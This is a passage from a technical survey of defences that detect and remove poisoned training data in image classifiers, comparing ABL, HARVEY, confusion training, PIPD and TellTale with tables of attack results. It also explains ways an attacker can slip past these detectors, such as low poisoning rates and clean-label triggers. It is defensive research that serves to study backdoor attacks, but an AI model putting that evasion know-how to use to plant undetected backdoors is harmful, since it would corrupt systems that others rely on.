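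The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class.

| Attack | ABL | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37% | 0.01% | 1.48% | 0.56% |
| Trojan | 1.24% | 0.22% | 1.92% | 0.93% |
| Blend | 6.59% | 55.48% | 5.77% | 0.58% |
| Label-consistent | 0.84% | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
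| Dynamic | 6.32% | 22.00% | 69.10% | 0.77% |
| WaNet | 55.81% | 99.72% | 32.73% | 1.22% |
| Lowest clean accuracy | 79.39% | 89.93% | 86.33% | 93.11% |

DBD did worse than HARVEY against every attack. The other four methods performed similarly against the simple attacks, and HARVEY's advantage comes almost entirely from its results against Blend, Dynamic and WaNet. HARVEY also kept clean accuracy within about one percentage point of the undefended network's.

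HARVEY achieves this by flagging many clean images along with the poisoned ones. Under BadNets, it flagged all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, for an isolation precision of 56%. CIFAR-10 has enough images per class that losing those 4,000 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The true positive rate was lowest for WaNet, at 98.54%, which left about 73 warped images in the clean pool. A similar number of patched images was enough for an attack in Turner and colleagues' experiment, but here WaNet succeeded only 1.22% of the time. This is presumably because a network needs more examples to learn a faint warp than to learn a patch.

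Results on a smaller network support learning the backdoor instead of the ordinary task. With WideResNet-16-1, five of the six attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time against D-ST, while none succeeded more than 1.83% of the time against HARVEY. A small network may have difficulty telling ten kinds of object apart without using dubious labels, but it can easily learn a trigger. The same reasoning applies to Tiny-ImageNet, which has many classes. DBD failed completely on that dataset, while no attack succeeded more than 0.48% of the time against HARVEY.

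Zhao and Wressnegger also tested HARVEY against an attacker who adds a decoy by replacing some clean images with many copies of a single one, which the network can learn as easily as a trigger. The highest attack success rate was 2.57%, and clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies replaced useful images. This attacker only adds a second easy pattern. One who made the trigger itself slow to learn would threaten the initial split, on which all the later rounds depend.

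### Confusing the network about everything except the trigger

Confusion training produces a similar reference model without relying on an initial ranking by loss. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, start with an ordinary network that has trained on the suspect dataset and learned the backdoor. They then continue the training with two batches at every step. One comes from the suspect dataset. The other is a "confusion batch" of images that the defender knows to be free of triggers, with deliberately wrong labels. The loss is

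[loss on the suspect batch + (*λ* − 1) · loss on the confusion batch] / *λ*

where *λ* is large enough for the confusion batch to dominate. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them. A frog in the confusion batch might be a "truck" at one step and a "ship" at the next, but it is never a "frog". The network therefore loses its ability to match ordinary frogs with their label. None of the trusted images has the patch, so nothing in the confusion batch contradicts the link between the patch and "airplane", and the suspect batches keep reinforcing it.

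The defender then flags every sample whose label in the dataset matches the network's prediction. A network that guessed evenly among ten classes would match about 10% of the clean labels by chance. Qi and colleagues leave the correct label out of the random draw to push the false positive rate below that level. They also run several rounds and drop the samples with the highest loss after each, which concentrates the poison as in HARVEY. They flag samples only in classes that seem to contain two distinct groups.

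Confusion training found between 96.0% and 100% of the poisoned samples in eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 3.5%. After Qi and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. Three of the attacks were designed to evade earlier detectors with cover samples, which make the backdoor harder to fit, and all three succeeded at least 95% of the time against ABL. Confusion training works better against these attacks because the network doesn't have to fit the trigger first, and only needs to still fit it once everything else has become unlearnable.

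The drawback is that the method needs trusted images. Qi and colleagues used 2,000, compared with ASD's 100 seeds, although the images don't need labels because the backdoored network can supply them. With only 250 trusted images, the false positive rate reached 21.4% in one attack and the true positive rate fell to 84.3% in another, but clean accuracy after retraining was still at least 91.7%. The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. A defender can avoid this by sorting the data with one type of network and training a different type on the result.

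### From extreme losses to the network's internal responses

ABL can find 500 poisoned images with almost perfect precision, but it misses the other 4,500. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) uses such a small, pure set to find the rest. Its defence, PIPD, uses the loss only to select the clearest cases, then examines how those samples affect the inside of the network.

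PIPD first trains a network with local gradient ascent. It takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as examples of poison and the 20% with the highest loss as examples of clean data. It then compares the two groups' effects on the network's channels. A channel is one of the many outputs of a convolutional layer, and each responds to some visual pattern. For each channel, PIPD calculates

gap = highest response among the suspects − (mean + 3 standard deviations among the clean examples)

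Suppose one channel responds to the patch. Its response to clean images has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and its highest response to a suspect is 4.0. The gap between that response and the point three standard deviations above the clean mean is 2.4. Another channel responds to blue sky. Its clean mean is also 1.0, but its standard deviation is 0.9 because some clean images contain a lot of sky. If its highest response to a suspect is 3.5, the gap is −0.2. PIPD selects the channels with the largest gaps in each layer and adds up their responses to each training sample. A clustering algorithm then divides the samples into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

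The sorting has to be repeated. After one round, BadNets still succeeded against the finished network 99.81% of the time and Blend 98.73%. After three rounds, both rates were below 1%. Each round adds the newly identified clean samples to the clean examples, which improves the estimates of the mean and standard deviation and therefore the choice of channels. The first estimates are probably poor because they come from the images with the highest loss, which aren't typical of clean data.

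The set of suspected poison samples stays the same throughout, so mistakes in it could persist. PIPD tolerates such mistakes because the formula uses the highest response among the suspects, which a few truly poisoned samples can supply. When Chen, Wu and Zhou replaced up to 80% of the suspects with clean images, PIPD still found at least 99.7% of the poisoned samples and flagged at most 0.62% of the clean ones across five attacks.

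Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PIPD had a true positive rate of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 0.06%. With 2,500 poisoned images in the set, that means it missed about one and flagged about 29 clean ones. It made no mistakes on six of the seven attacks. But Chen, Wu and Zhou tested nine attacks, and the average omits WaNet and an adaptive attack, two of the hardest to isolate. The finished network did resist both, with attack success rates of 0.91% and 1.19%. All the attacks poisoned at least 5% of the data, so there were more than enough poisoned images to fill the lowest 1%.

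### Reading the whole loss curve

A ranking after epoch 20 ignores most of the loss values a defender could record. TellTale, a detector from Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, uses each sample's loss over many epochs. It trains an ordinary network to convergence, records every sample's loss curve, and processes the curves as follows:

1. It cuts off the epochs before the loss on validation data levels off.
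2. An encoder, a small network for sequences, compresses each remaining curve into a shorter list of numbers with less noise.
3. A Fourier transform turns this list into a spectrum.
4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups samples with similar spectra and treats isolated ones as outliers.

DBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance, which matters because most datasets contain no poison. An algorithm that always makes two groups would flag a large part of a clean dataset. When Gao, Peng and colleagues tried *k*-means with two groups on clean data, it flagged 50.97% of the samples.

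A Fourier transform describes a sequence as a sum of waves with different frequencies. For a sequence of *n* values, it computes

*F*ₖ = Σ *x*ₜ e^(−2π*ikt*/*n*)

where *t* is the position in the sequence and *k* sets the frequency. Take two samples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 over four epochs. Their average loss is the same, so a threshold on the average can't separate them. At *k* = 0, the transform simply adds up the values and gives 0.4 for both. At *k* = 2, it alternately adds and subtracts them, which gives 0 for the steady curve and −0.4 for the alternating one. TellTale describes each wave by its amplitude, which is its size, and its phase, which is the point in its cycle where it starts.

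### Is TellTale still measuring fast fitting?

TellTale discards the early epochs that ABL relies on. In a 120-epoch BadNets run on CIFAR-10, it used losses only from epoch 93 onwards, long after the network had fitted the patch. When it used losses from all 120 epochs, its detection rate fell from 99.90% to 90.21% and its false positive rate rose from 0.17% to 2.13%. The useful signal seems to be how a sample's loss fluctuates once training has settled, rather than how fast it first fell. Gao, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between poisoned and clean samples to the network learning the backdoor and the ordinary task as two separate tasks. The poisoned samples also depend on one shared shortcut, so small changes to the network's weights should affect their losses in similar ways.

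This approach can work even when poisoned samples don't have unusually low losses. A partial backdoor, for example, responds to the trigger only on images from one chosen class, such as airplanes. In tests by Gao, Peng and colleagues, its poisoned samples often had higher losses than clean ones, so ABL's ranking would fail. TellTale found 97.35% of the poisoned samples.

The contribution of the Fourier transform itself is harder to judge. Removing it lowered the detection rate to 83.30% and raised the false positive rate to 40.10% in one test. But a Fourier transform preserves the relative distances between sequences, so it can't by itself separate groups that were already mixed. Converting the result to amplitude and phase does change these distances, which may explain the improvement.

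Part of the drop may also come from a change in scale. The standard software function that TellTale uses for the transform multiplies all distances by the square root of the sequence's length, or about 5.5 for 30 numbers. DBSCAN counts two samples as neighbours if they are within a fixed radius, which Gao, Peng and colleagues set to 5. They don't mention choosing a new radius for the test without the transform, so the old one may no longer have suited the data. The transform also acts on the encoder's output, whose numbers needn't correspond to successive epochs, so its "frequencies" may not represent fluctuations in the loss.

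### TellTale's results

The abstract of *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* gives a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% "in all our evaluations". The results in the body of the paper are good but don't quite support these bounds.

| Test | Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
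| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Partial backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Recordings of spoken digits | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Estimating age from photographs | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10 without poison | 0% | – | 1.24% |

The spoken digits fall below the stated minimum, and the clean dataset exceeds the stated maximum. A different problem arises with Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a specially optimised trigger, which poisons only 25 images. TellTale found 24 of them (a detection rate of 96%) but also flagged about 305 clean images (a false positive rate of 0.61%), so only about 7% of the flagged samples were poisoned. A defender who discards all the flagged samples loses very little data, but anyone using them to identify a malicious supplier would have to be more careful.

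Age estimation is an unusual test because its output is a number instead of a class. TellTale can handle it because it needs only each sample's loss, whereas confusion training compares predicted classes with labels.

Some of the poisoned samples that TellTale misses may be harmless. It missed 67 of the WaNet images, but the backdoored network didn't assign 40 of them to the target class, so those 40 apparently contributed little to the backdoor.

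### What to do with the suspects

Discarding the suspected samples is the simplest option, and it works well once a defence finds nearly all the poison. HARVEY, confusion training and TellTale all do this. Qi and colleagues point out that the defender can then train any kind of network on the cleaned dataset.

When the split is good enough, using the suspected samples in more elaborate ways adds little. Zhao and Wressnegger tried replacing HARVEY's final training with MixMatch, which uses the suspected samples without their labels. Across four attacks, the highest attack success rate fell from 1.22% to 0.48% and clean accuracy hardly changed, but the final training took six times as long.

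PIPD unlearns suspects by raising the loss on each one only while the network still predicts its label in the dataset. Once the network no longer classifies a patched frog as an airplane, PIPD stops raising the loss on that image. This avoids the unlimited gradient ascent that makes ABL's unlearning risky. Chen, Wu and Zhou compared the two unlearning methods on the same isolated samples. Both removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell sharply with ABL's method and stayed high with PIPD's.

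Relabelling poisoned images correctly requires a network without the backdoor, and Li and colleagues didn't have one when they tried it. Under the Blend attack, HARVEY's final network assigns the poisoned images to their original classes, so it could supply correct labels. But by then the defender already has a clean network and gains little from a few thousand more images.

A defender can also divert the backdoor into a part of the system that they later ignore, without having to decide which samples are poisoned. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* uses a side branch for this, while CBD uses a separate first network. It is hard to make that part learn only the backdoor. If CBD's first network trains too briefly, it may miss the trigger. If it trains too long, it also learns ordinary features, and the second network is then trained to avoid those too.

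CBD failed in both ways on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the Dynamic attack succeeded 99.36% of the time against CBD with ResNet-18. Under the Trojan attack, CBD cut the success rate to 5.57% but also reduced clean accuracy from 97.06% to 54.20%. Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that traffic signs are so easy to learn that the first network doesn't differ clearly enough from a clean one.

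### How far can published comparisons be trusted?

Each new defence does best in the paper that introduces it, so the results those papers report for older defences are a useful check. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against ABL with ResNet-18, as measured by three groups each promoting a competing method.

| Tests by | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blend | Dynamic | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
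| Qi and colleagues | Kept low, chosen for each attack | 7.7% | 6.9% | 95.8% | 22.1% |
| Chen, Wu and Zhou | 5% | 1.11% | 1.65% | 5.16% | 2.23% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 10% | 0.37% | 6.59% | 6.32% | 55.81% |

In all three, ABL mostly stops BadNets and Blend. For Dynamic and WaNet, the results range from a nearly complete defence to a usable backdoor. A low poisoning rate may explain why Dynamic defeated ABL in the first row, but not why WaNet did so much better at 10% than at 5%, since a higher rate should make the poison easier to isolate.

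Settings account for some of the variation. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of ABL's loss threshold and reported results for the one that defended best, which favours ABL, as it did in the original ASD tests. For CBD, they chose the number of epochs that gave the highest clean accuracy. A real defender could choose the same way, but a different number of epochs might have removed more of the backdoor.

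Chen, Wu and Zhou apparently also gave ABL the number of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't know. They report that under Blend it flagged 87.68% of the poisoned images and 0.64% of the clean ones. That is 2,496 images in total, almost exactly the number of poisoned images in the set. At its usual isolation rate of 1%, ABL couldn't have flagged more than 20% of the poisoned images.

Some comparisons combine results that probably come from different experiments. Chen, Wu and Zhou write that they reproduced DBD's results with its public code. But their attack success rates for BadNets, Blend and WaNet (0.96%, 1.73% and 0.39%) are the same, to the second decimal place, as those Huang and colleagues had published. Independent training runs would almost never agree so closely.

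Their figures for how well DBD sorts the samples suggest otherwise. DBD kept the labels of about 480 poisoned images under BadNets, compared with 8 in the original paper. Under Dynamic, it kept the labels of about 1,960 of the 2,500 poisoned images, yet the reported attack success rate was only 8.48%. When Gao and colleagues tested DBD against Dynamic for the ASD paper, the attack succeeded every time, which is much more plausible with that many false labels.

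The HARVEY paper has smaller inconsistencies. It gives 1.43% as HARVEY's worst attack success rate with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the highest of the six individual results is 1.22%. It also describes HARVEY as slightly faster than ABL and CBD, but the measured times are 0.95 hours for HARVEY, 0.56 for ABL and 0.60 for CBD. These errors don't change the main result, but they are reasons to be cautious about small differences.

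Tests by competitors are better evidence, particularly when they confirm a rival's strengths. Gao, Peng and colleagues found that confusion training detected 96.80% of the samples behind a partial backdoor, with a false positive rate of 2.35%, which is consistent with the results Qi and colleagues had reported for similar attacks. In the same tests, confusion training found only 12% of the Narcissus samples, a weakness the original paper had not covered.

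## What happens when few samples are poisoned, or none?

Most of the tests so far poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set, but an attacker often needs far less. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

A low poisoning rate causes two problems for a defender who ranks samples by loss. The network fits the poisoned samples more slowly, so they may not be near the bottom of the ranking. The defender may also flag more samples than were poisoned, in which case many flagged samples are clean even if the ranking is perfect.

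| Poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Trigger size needed in the toy model | Best possible precision, 500 flagged | Best possible precision, 2,500 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 6.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 500 | 14.0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 25.7 | 30% | 6% |

The third column gives the threshold for trigger size from the two-weight model of the first training step, with a natural feature of size 1. Spreading the natural signal over 16 features would cut every threshold to a quarter, but the trigger would still have to be more than six times as strong at a poisoning rate of 0.3% as at 10%.

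At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, about 86% of batches of 50 contain no poisoned image. The network needs 33 epochs to process as many poisoned images as it would in one epoch at a rate of 10%, but ABL isolates its suspects after 20 epochs.

With only 150 poisoned images among the 500 that ABL isolates, precision can't exceed 30%. ABL can still remove the backdoor if it isolates all 150, because the remaining data then contains no examples of the trigger, and poisoned images make up 30% of those whose loss ABL raises. However, ABL also unlearns 350 clean images. Isolating fewer images would reduce that number, but it wouldn't help if the poisoned images aren't the ones with the lowest loss.

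### One patch attack at two poisoning rates

Guo and colleagues ran the same attacks with 5% and 0.3% of the training samples poisoned, against eight existing defences and one of their own, using CIFAR-10 and a network built on ResNet-18. Their "Pattern" attack is a BadNets-style dirty-label attack with a 6 × 6 patch in the bottom right corner. Without a defence, it succeeded 100% of the time at the higher poisoning rate and 99% at the lower. A network trained on clean data misclassified 3% of the patched images as the target class, so a success rate of about 3% after a defence may mean no backdoor is left.

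The table shows the shares of poisoned and clean images that each defence flagged. It leaves out CBD, which doesn't flag individual samples. VaB discards samples with a low loss after three epochs, then trains on the rest with semi-supervised learning. PGRL is the defence that Guo and colleagues propose.

| Defence | Poisoned flagged, 5% rate | Clean flagged, 5% rate | Poisoned flagged, 0.3% rate | Clean flagged, 0.3% rate |
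|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| PIPD | 95% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ASD | 100% | 47% | 12% | 50% |
| VaB | 100% | 19% | 65% | 36% |
| DBD | 99% | 47% | 100% | 49% |
| D-ST | 100% | 8% | 100% | 7% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 23% | 100% | 41% |
| PGRL | 99% | 2% | 100% | 3% |

Guo and colleagues had ABL isolate the 5% of samples with the lowest loss, or 2,500 images, instead of the usual 1%. At the 0.3% poisoning rate, those 2,500 included three of the 150 poisoned images, while a random pick would have caught seven or eight on average. At the 5% poisoning rate, the published percentages correspond to about 2,375 poisoned and 475 clean images. That total of 2,850 is more than ABL could have isolated, and rounding explains only part of the excess. Even so, most of the images ABL isolated at this rate must have been poisoned.

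ABL did worse than chance even though Guo and colleagues found that poisoned images still tended to have lower losses than clean ones at 0.3% poisoning. After ten epochs, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image has a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one, was lower than at 5% poisoning but still above one half. Both results can hold if the poisoned images had moderately low losses while thousands of easy clean images had even lower ones. The network would then be fitting the poisoned images faster than the average clean image, but ABL selects only the images with the very lowest losses.

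With a ranking this poor, unlearning can even strengthen the backdoor. If every patched image has the same loss ℓ, the 147 in the remainder and the three in the isolated set contribute the following to ABL's objective:

(147/47,500)ℓ − (3/2,500)ℓ ≈ 0.0031ℓ − 0.0012ℓ = +0.0019ℓ

The sign is now positive, so training lowers the objective by fitting the patched images better. ABL's objective works against a backdoor only if the isolated set contains a larger share of poison than the remainder. Guo and colleagues trained on the remainder first and unlearned the isolated images afterwards, so this calculation doesn't describe their run exactly. But their network trained for 180 epochs on a remainder that contained 147 patched images, almost all of those in the attack.

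PIPD starts from the set of suspect images that ABL isolates. Chen, Wu and Zhou had shown that PIPD works even when 80% of those suspects are clean, but here 99.9% were clean, and PIPD found none of the poisoned images.

ASD flagged only 18 of the 150 poisoned images (12%), although it flagged half of all clean images. The other 132 went into the clean pool, where they made up about 0.5% of the labelled images, a higher share than in the original dataset. The meta-split is a likely cause, because it works only if the copy of the network learns the trigger within one epoch. 150 examples may be too few for that, in which case a patched frog looks like a hard clean sample. ASD's results also vary a lot between runs, and Guo and colleagues give only one figure per test, so 12% may not be typical.

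### Defences that don't need fast fitting

DBD does at least as well at the lower poisoning rate. It treats high loss as a sign of poisoning, so it works when the network hasn't learned the trigger, and the network is less likely to learn a rarer trigger early. D-ST, which doesn't sort images by loss, also found every poisoned image.

Confusion training did too, but with only 100 trusted images it flagged 41% of the clean images, or about 20,000. Guo and colleagues report that it separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly with 2,000 trusted images, the number its designers used.

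PGRL also uses 100 trusted images, ten per class. One of its two parts compares each training image's features with those of the trusted images that have the same label. Images far from all of them get a negative weight, so that training raises their loss until the network no longer predicts their label. A patched frog labelled "airplane" usually has features unlike those of a trusted airplane, whether the attacker has poisoned 150 images or 2,500. Used alone, this part flagged 99% of the poisoned images at the 0.3% rate and 1% of the clean ones. The other part compares labels with the network's predictions and mainly helps against cover samples.

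### Why a slowly fitted trigger still works

ABL ranks the samples after 10 or 20 epochs, but the attacker benefits from the whole training run, and a rare trigger influences the network more as training continues. The cross-entropy gradient on the score of a sample's label has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that label. Early on, the network is wrong about most images, so 150 poisoned ones supply about 0.3% of the total gradient size. Suppose the network later gives clean images' labels a probability of 0.98 and poisoned images' labels only 0.02. The gradient size is then 0.02 per clean image and 0.98 per poisoned one, so the same 150 images supply about 13% of the total.

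The poisoning rate therefore affects the speed of fitting much more than the success rate at the end of training. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, Gao, Peng and colleagues measured a success rate for BadNets of 97.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.80% at 5%. Because the tenfold increase added less than three percentage points, an attacker who wants to avoid detection has good reason to poison fewer images.

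A defender can also wait until the network has had time to learn even a rare trigger, as TellTale does. In the same tests by Gao, Peng and colleagues, TellTale found 98.30% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.22% of the clean ones at the 0.5% poisoning rate. At the 5% rate, it found 99.45% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones.

Precision still falls when fewer samples are poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, TellTale's figures correspond to flagging about 2,486 poisoned images and 81 clean ones, a precision of 97%. At 0.5%, they correspond to 246 poisoned and 109 clean, a precision of 69%. The detector's accuracy on each kind of image is almost the same at both rates, but precision drops because poisoned images are ten times rarer at 0.5%. A defender who discards the flagged images loses little, since 109 clean images are a tiny part of the dataset.

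### Where between 1% and 0.3% does ABL give way?

The failure at 0.3% contrasts with Li and colleagues' own results at a 1% poisoning rate, where ABL did slightly better than at 10%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR undefended, 1% poisoned | ASR with ABL, 1% poisoned | ASR with ABL, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.52% | 3.01% | 3.04% |
| Trojan | 97.11% | 3.16% | 3.81% |
| Blend | 99.48% | 8.58% | 16.23% |
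| Dynamic | 99.87% | 13.36% | 18.46% |
| SIG | 62.13% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Label-consistent | 54.39% | 0% | 0% |

Clean accuracy with ABL was between 84% and 89%, higher than without it for every attack. Li and colleagues had expected the success rates to fall further at 1%. Their expectation is reasonable if the ranking remains good, because isolating 500 of 5,000 poisoned images leaves 4,500 in the training data, while isolating most of 500 leaves few.

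However, the test used the most favourable isolation rate possible. ABL isolated 500 images from a set with 500 poisoned ones, so a perfect ranking would have isolated every poisoned image and no clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate could choose this isolation rate only by luck.

The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to show that ABL breaks down somewhere between 1% and 0.3%. Li and colleagues trained a small WideResNet for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 before isolation. Guo and colleagues trained a larger network for ten epochs at a rate of 0.01, and they don't mention local gradient ascent in their description of this stage. With half the epochs and a tenth of the learning rate, their network may have trained too little to learn a rare patch. The same settings worked at 5%, so the lower poisoning rate certainly contributed to the failure at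 0.3%. The breaking point for those settings lies somewhere between 5% and 0.3%, and longer training might move it.

Two earlier results suggest that detection can start to fail when around 0.5% of the samples are poisoned, and that this depends on the attack. When Shen and Sanghavi marked 0.5% of CIFAR-10 with a simple shape, the network fitted the clean images first. At low poisoning rates, Qi and colleagues found that ABL largely stopped the BadNets attack but hardly affected the Dynamic attack. Running ABL at 1%, 0.7%, 0.5% and 0.3%, with all other settings fixed, and recording the isolation precision each time would show the effect of the poisoning rate much better than comparing separate papers.

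### A low rate on a dataset with many classes

The same poisoning rate can cover different shares of the target class on different datasets. Zhao and Wressnegger used a 10% rate for most of their main tests of HARVEY, but their label-consistent attack on Tiny-ImageNet altered only 0.5% of the dataset. Because Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, that was enough to alter all 500 images of the target class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time.

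HARVEY found 495 of the 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 235 clean ones. The attack then never succeeded. ABL also cut the attack's success rate to 0.01%, even though at least half of the 1,000 images it isolated must have been clean.

A 0.5% share is small on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the data. On Tiny-ImageNet it is the size of an ordinary class, so the natural features of any one class are as rare as the trigger. The trigger was also on every image with the target label, whereas in the Pattern attack at 0.3% the patch was on only about 3% of the images with that label. A defender should therefore compare the likely number of poisoned samples with the size of a class as well as the size of the dataset.

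This one test doesn't establish that HARVEY would find 150 patched images on CIFAR-10. HARVEY's first split depends less on an exact ranking than ABL's does, because the poisoned images only have to be in the lower-loss half. But even if all 150 were there, they would make up 0.6% of the suspects, so the reference model would have to start learning the backdoor from a set in which the trigger was still very rare.

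### Data that nobody has poisoned

When no samples are poisoned, a method that isolates a fixed share of the training set isolates only clean samples. On CIFAR-10, ABL isolates 500 clean images and unlearns them. DBD and ASD drop the labels of about 25,000 images but still train on the images.

Li and colleagues measured how ABL affects accuracy when no training samples are poisoned. Clean accuracy fell from 89.12% to 88.41% on CIFAR-10, from 97.87% to 96.41% on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and from 89.93% to 88.31% on their ImageNet subset. The drops are probably small because the two halves of ABL's objective largely oppose each other on clean data. One half raises the loss on 500 isolated but ordinary images, while the other lowers it on thousands of similar ones. Unlike patched images, the isolated images have no distinctive feature that the network could unlearn without affecting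 the rest.

Only ABL used data augmentation, so a fairer comparison with the undefended network might show a larger drop in accuracy. For each of the three repair methods, the accuracies that Li and colleagues list on clean data end in the same decimals on all three datasets. NAD's are 88.18%, 95.18% and 88.18%, and the accuracies always end in .14 for one of the other methods and .49 for the other. Separate training runs would almost never produce this, so these accuracies are poor evidence that ABL does better than those methods on clean data.

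PGRL caused a similar drop in accuracy in a test by Guo and colleagues on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, from 93% with ordinary training to 92%.

False alarms vary much more between methods. Gao, Peng and colleagues ran three detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Clean images flagged | Number out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 37.02% | about 18,500 |
| Confusion training | 6.59% | about 3,300 |
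| TellTale | 1.24% | about 620 |

ASSET trains a network to have a low loss on trusted images, then raises the loss across the whole suspect dataset. On a poisoned dataset, the two steps roughly cancel out for clean samples and leave the poisoned ones with a high loss. The method assumes that the dataset contains poison, and when there is none, it flags more than a third of the data. Gao, Peng and colleagues point out that this could lead a company to accuse an honest data supplier of an attack.

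Even with TellTale's low figure, a defender can't tell from the number of flagged images whether an attack has taken place. With BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, TellTale flagged almost all of the 500 poisoned images and about 84 clean ones, but it flagged more images in total when the dataset was clean. The labels of the flagged images may be more useful. A dirty-label attack with one target class should put most of them under a single label, and a person could then check a few dozen for obvious errors, such as frogs labelled "airplane".

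## What happens when labels are correct or the attacker slows the fitting?

In a clean-label attack on the "airplane" class, every poisoned image really shows an airplane, so checking flagged images for wrong labels, such as frogs labelled "airplane", won't reveal the attack. The correct label also makes the loss harder to interpret. The network can recognise a patched airplane by its wings, so a low loss doesn't mean it has learned the patch. A high loss is also less likely, since the label fits the picture.

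### The toy model with correct labels

In the two-weight model of the first training step, a clean-label attacker takes a fraction *r* of the whole set from class +1, adds a trigger of size *a*, and leaves the label at +1. They may also change the natural feature in those samples from *m* to *sm*. At *s* = 1 the feature is intact, at *s* = 0 it is gone, and at *s* = −1 it points to the other class. The margins after the first step are

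clean margin = (*η*/2) · [1 − *r*(1 − *s*)]*m*²

poisoned margin = (*η*/2) · {*r* *a*² + *s*[1 − *r*(1 − *s*)]*m*²}

With the natural feature intact, the clean margin is *m*² and the poisoned margin is *m*² + *r* *a*², in units of *η*/2, so the poisoned samples lead by only *r* *a*². If the trigger is as large as the natural feature, that lead is 10% of the clean margin at a 10% poisoning rate and 0.3% at a 0.3% rate. All clean samples are equally easy to fit in the toy model, but in a real dataset, thousands of easy clean images could have a lower loss than poisoned ones with such a small lead.

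Weakening the natural feature shrinks the poisoned samples' lead, and reverses it unless the trigger is strong. The table gives the trigger size above which they still lead, with *m* = 1.

| Natural feature in the poisoned samples | 10% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (*s* = 1) | Any size | Any size |
| Halved (*s* = 0.5) | 2.2 | 12.9 |
| Removed (*s* = 0) | 3.0 | 18.2 |
| Reversed (*s* = −1) | 4.0 | 25.7 |

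The bottom row matches the thresholds for a dirty-label attack. An airplane image that is still labelled "airplane" but has been altered until the network classifies it as a frog poses the same problem as a frog labelled "airplane".

Attackers still have a reason to weaken the feature, because the network then has to rely on the trigger. They have to compromise, because the better a sample trains the network to use the trigger, the less it blends in with clean samples and the more it behaves like a mislabelled one.

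### What did "10%" mean in the ABL tests?

ABL cut the success rates of SIG and the label-consistent attack (CL) to below 0.1% on CIFAR-10, at stated poisoning rates of both 10% and 1%. If 10% is a share of the whole training set, the attacker altered all 5,000 images of the target class, airplanes, and the network had no unaltered airplane images to learn from.

Li and colleagues also list a 10% poisoning rate for SIG on GTSRB and their ImageNet subset. That rate can't be a share of the whole training set for every dataset, because a clean-label attack like SIG can't poison more images than the target class has. A tenth of GTSRB is about 3,925 images, more than any of its 43 classes contains. A tenth of the ImageNet subset is 1,241 images, while its 12 classes average 1,034.

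The percentages may instead be shares of the target class. The 10% test on CIFAR-10 would then have had 500 poisoned images and the 1% test only 50, or 0.1% of the dataset. The accuracy of the undefended networks fits this reading slightly better, since clean accuracy under CL was 83.43% at the higher rate and 83.78% at the lower. If every airplane in the training set had carried a patch, the network might have failed to recognise many airplanes without one, lowering accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

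Li and colleagues don't specify which share they mean, so we can't tell from their results how ABL's success depends on the number of clean-label samples. If the 1% test had only 50 poisoned images, it would be the strongest evidence that ABL works at low poisoning rates. But both attacks were much weaker at that rate even without a defence.

### The label-consistent attack is an easy opponent

Later tests confirm that ABL stops the label-consistent attack, so correct labels don't defeat ABL by themselves. In one test, on the VGGFace2 face dataset, ABL cut this attack's success rate from 98.9% to 0%, while five other attacks still had success rates of 19.6% to 96.7%. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports these figures with ABL's loss threshold tuned for each attack.

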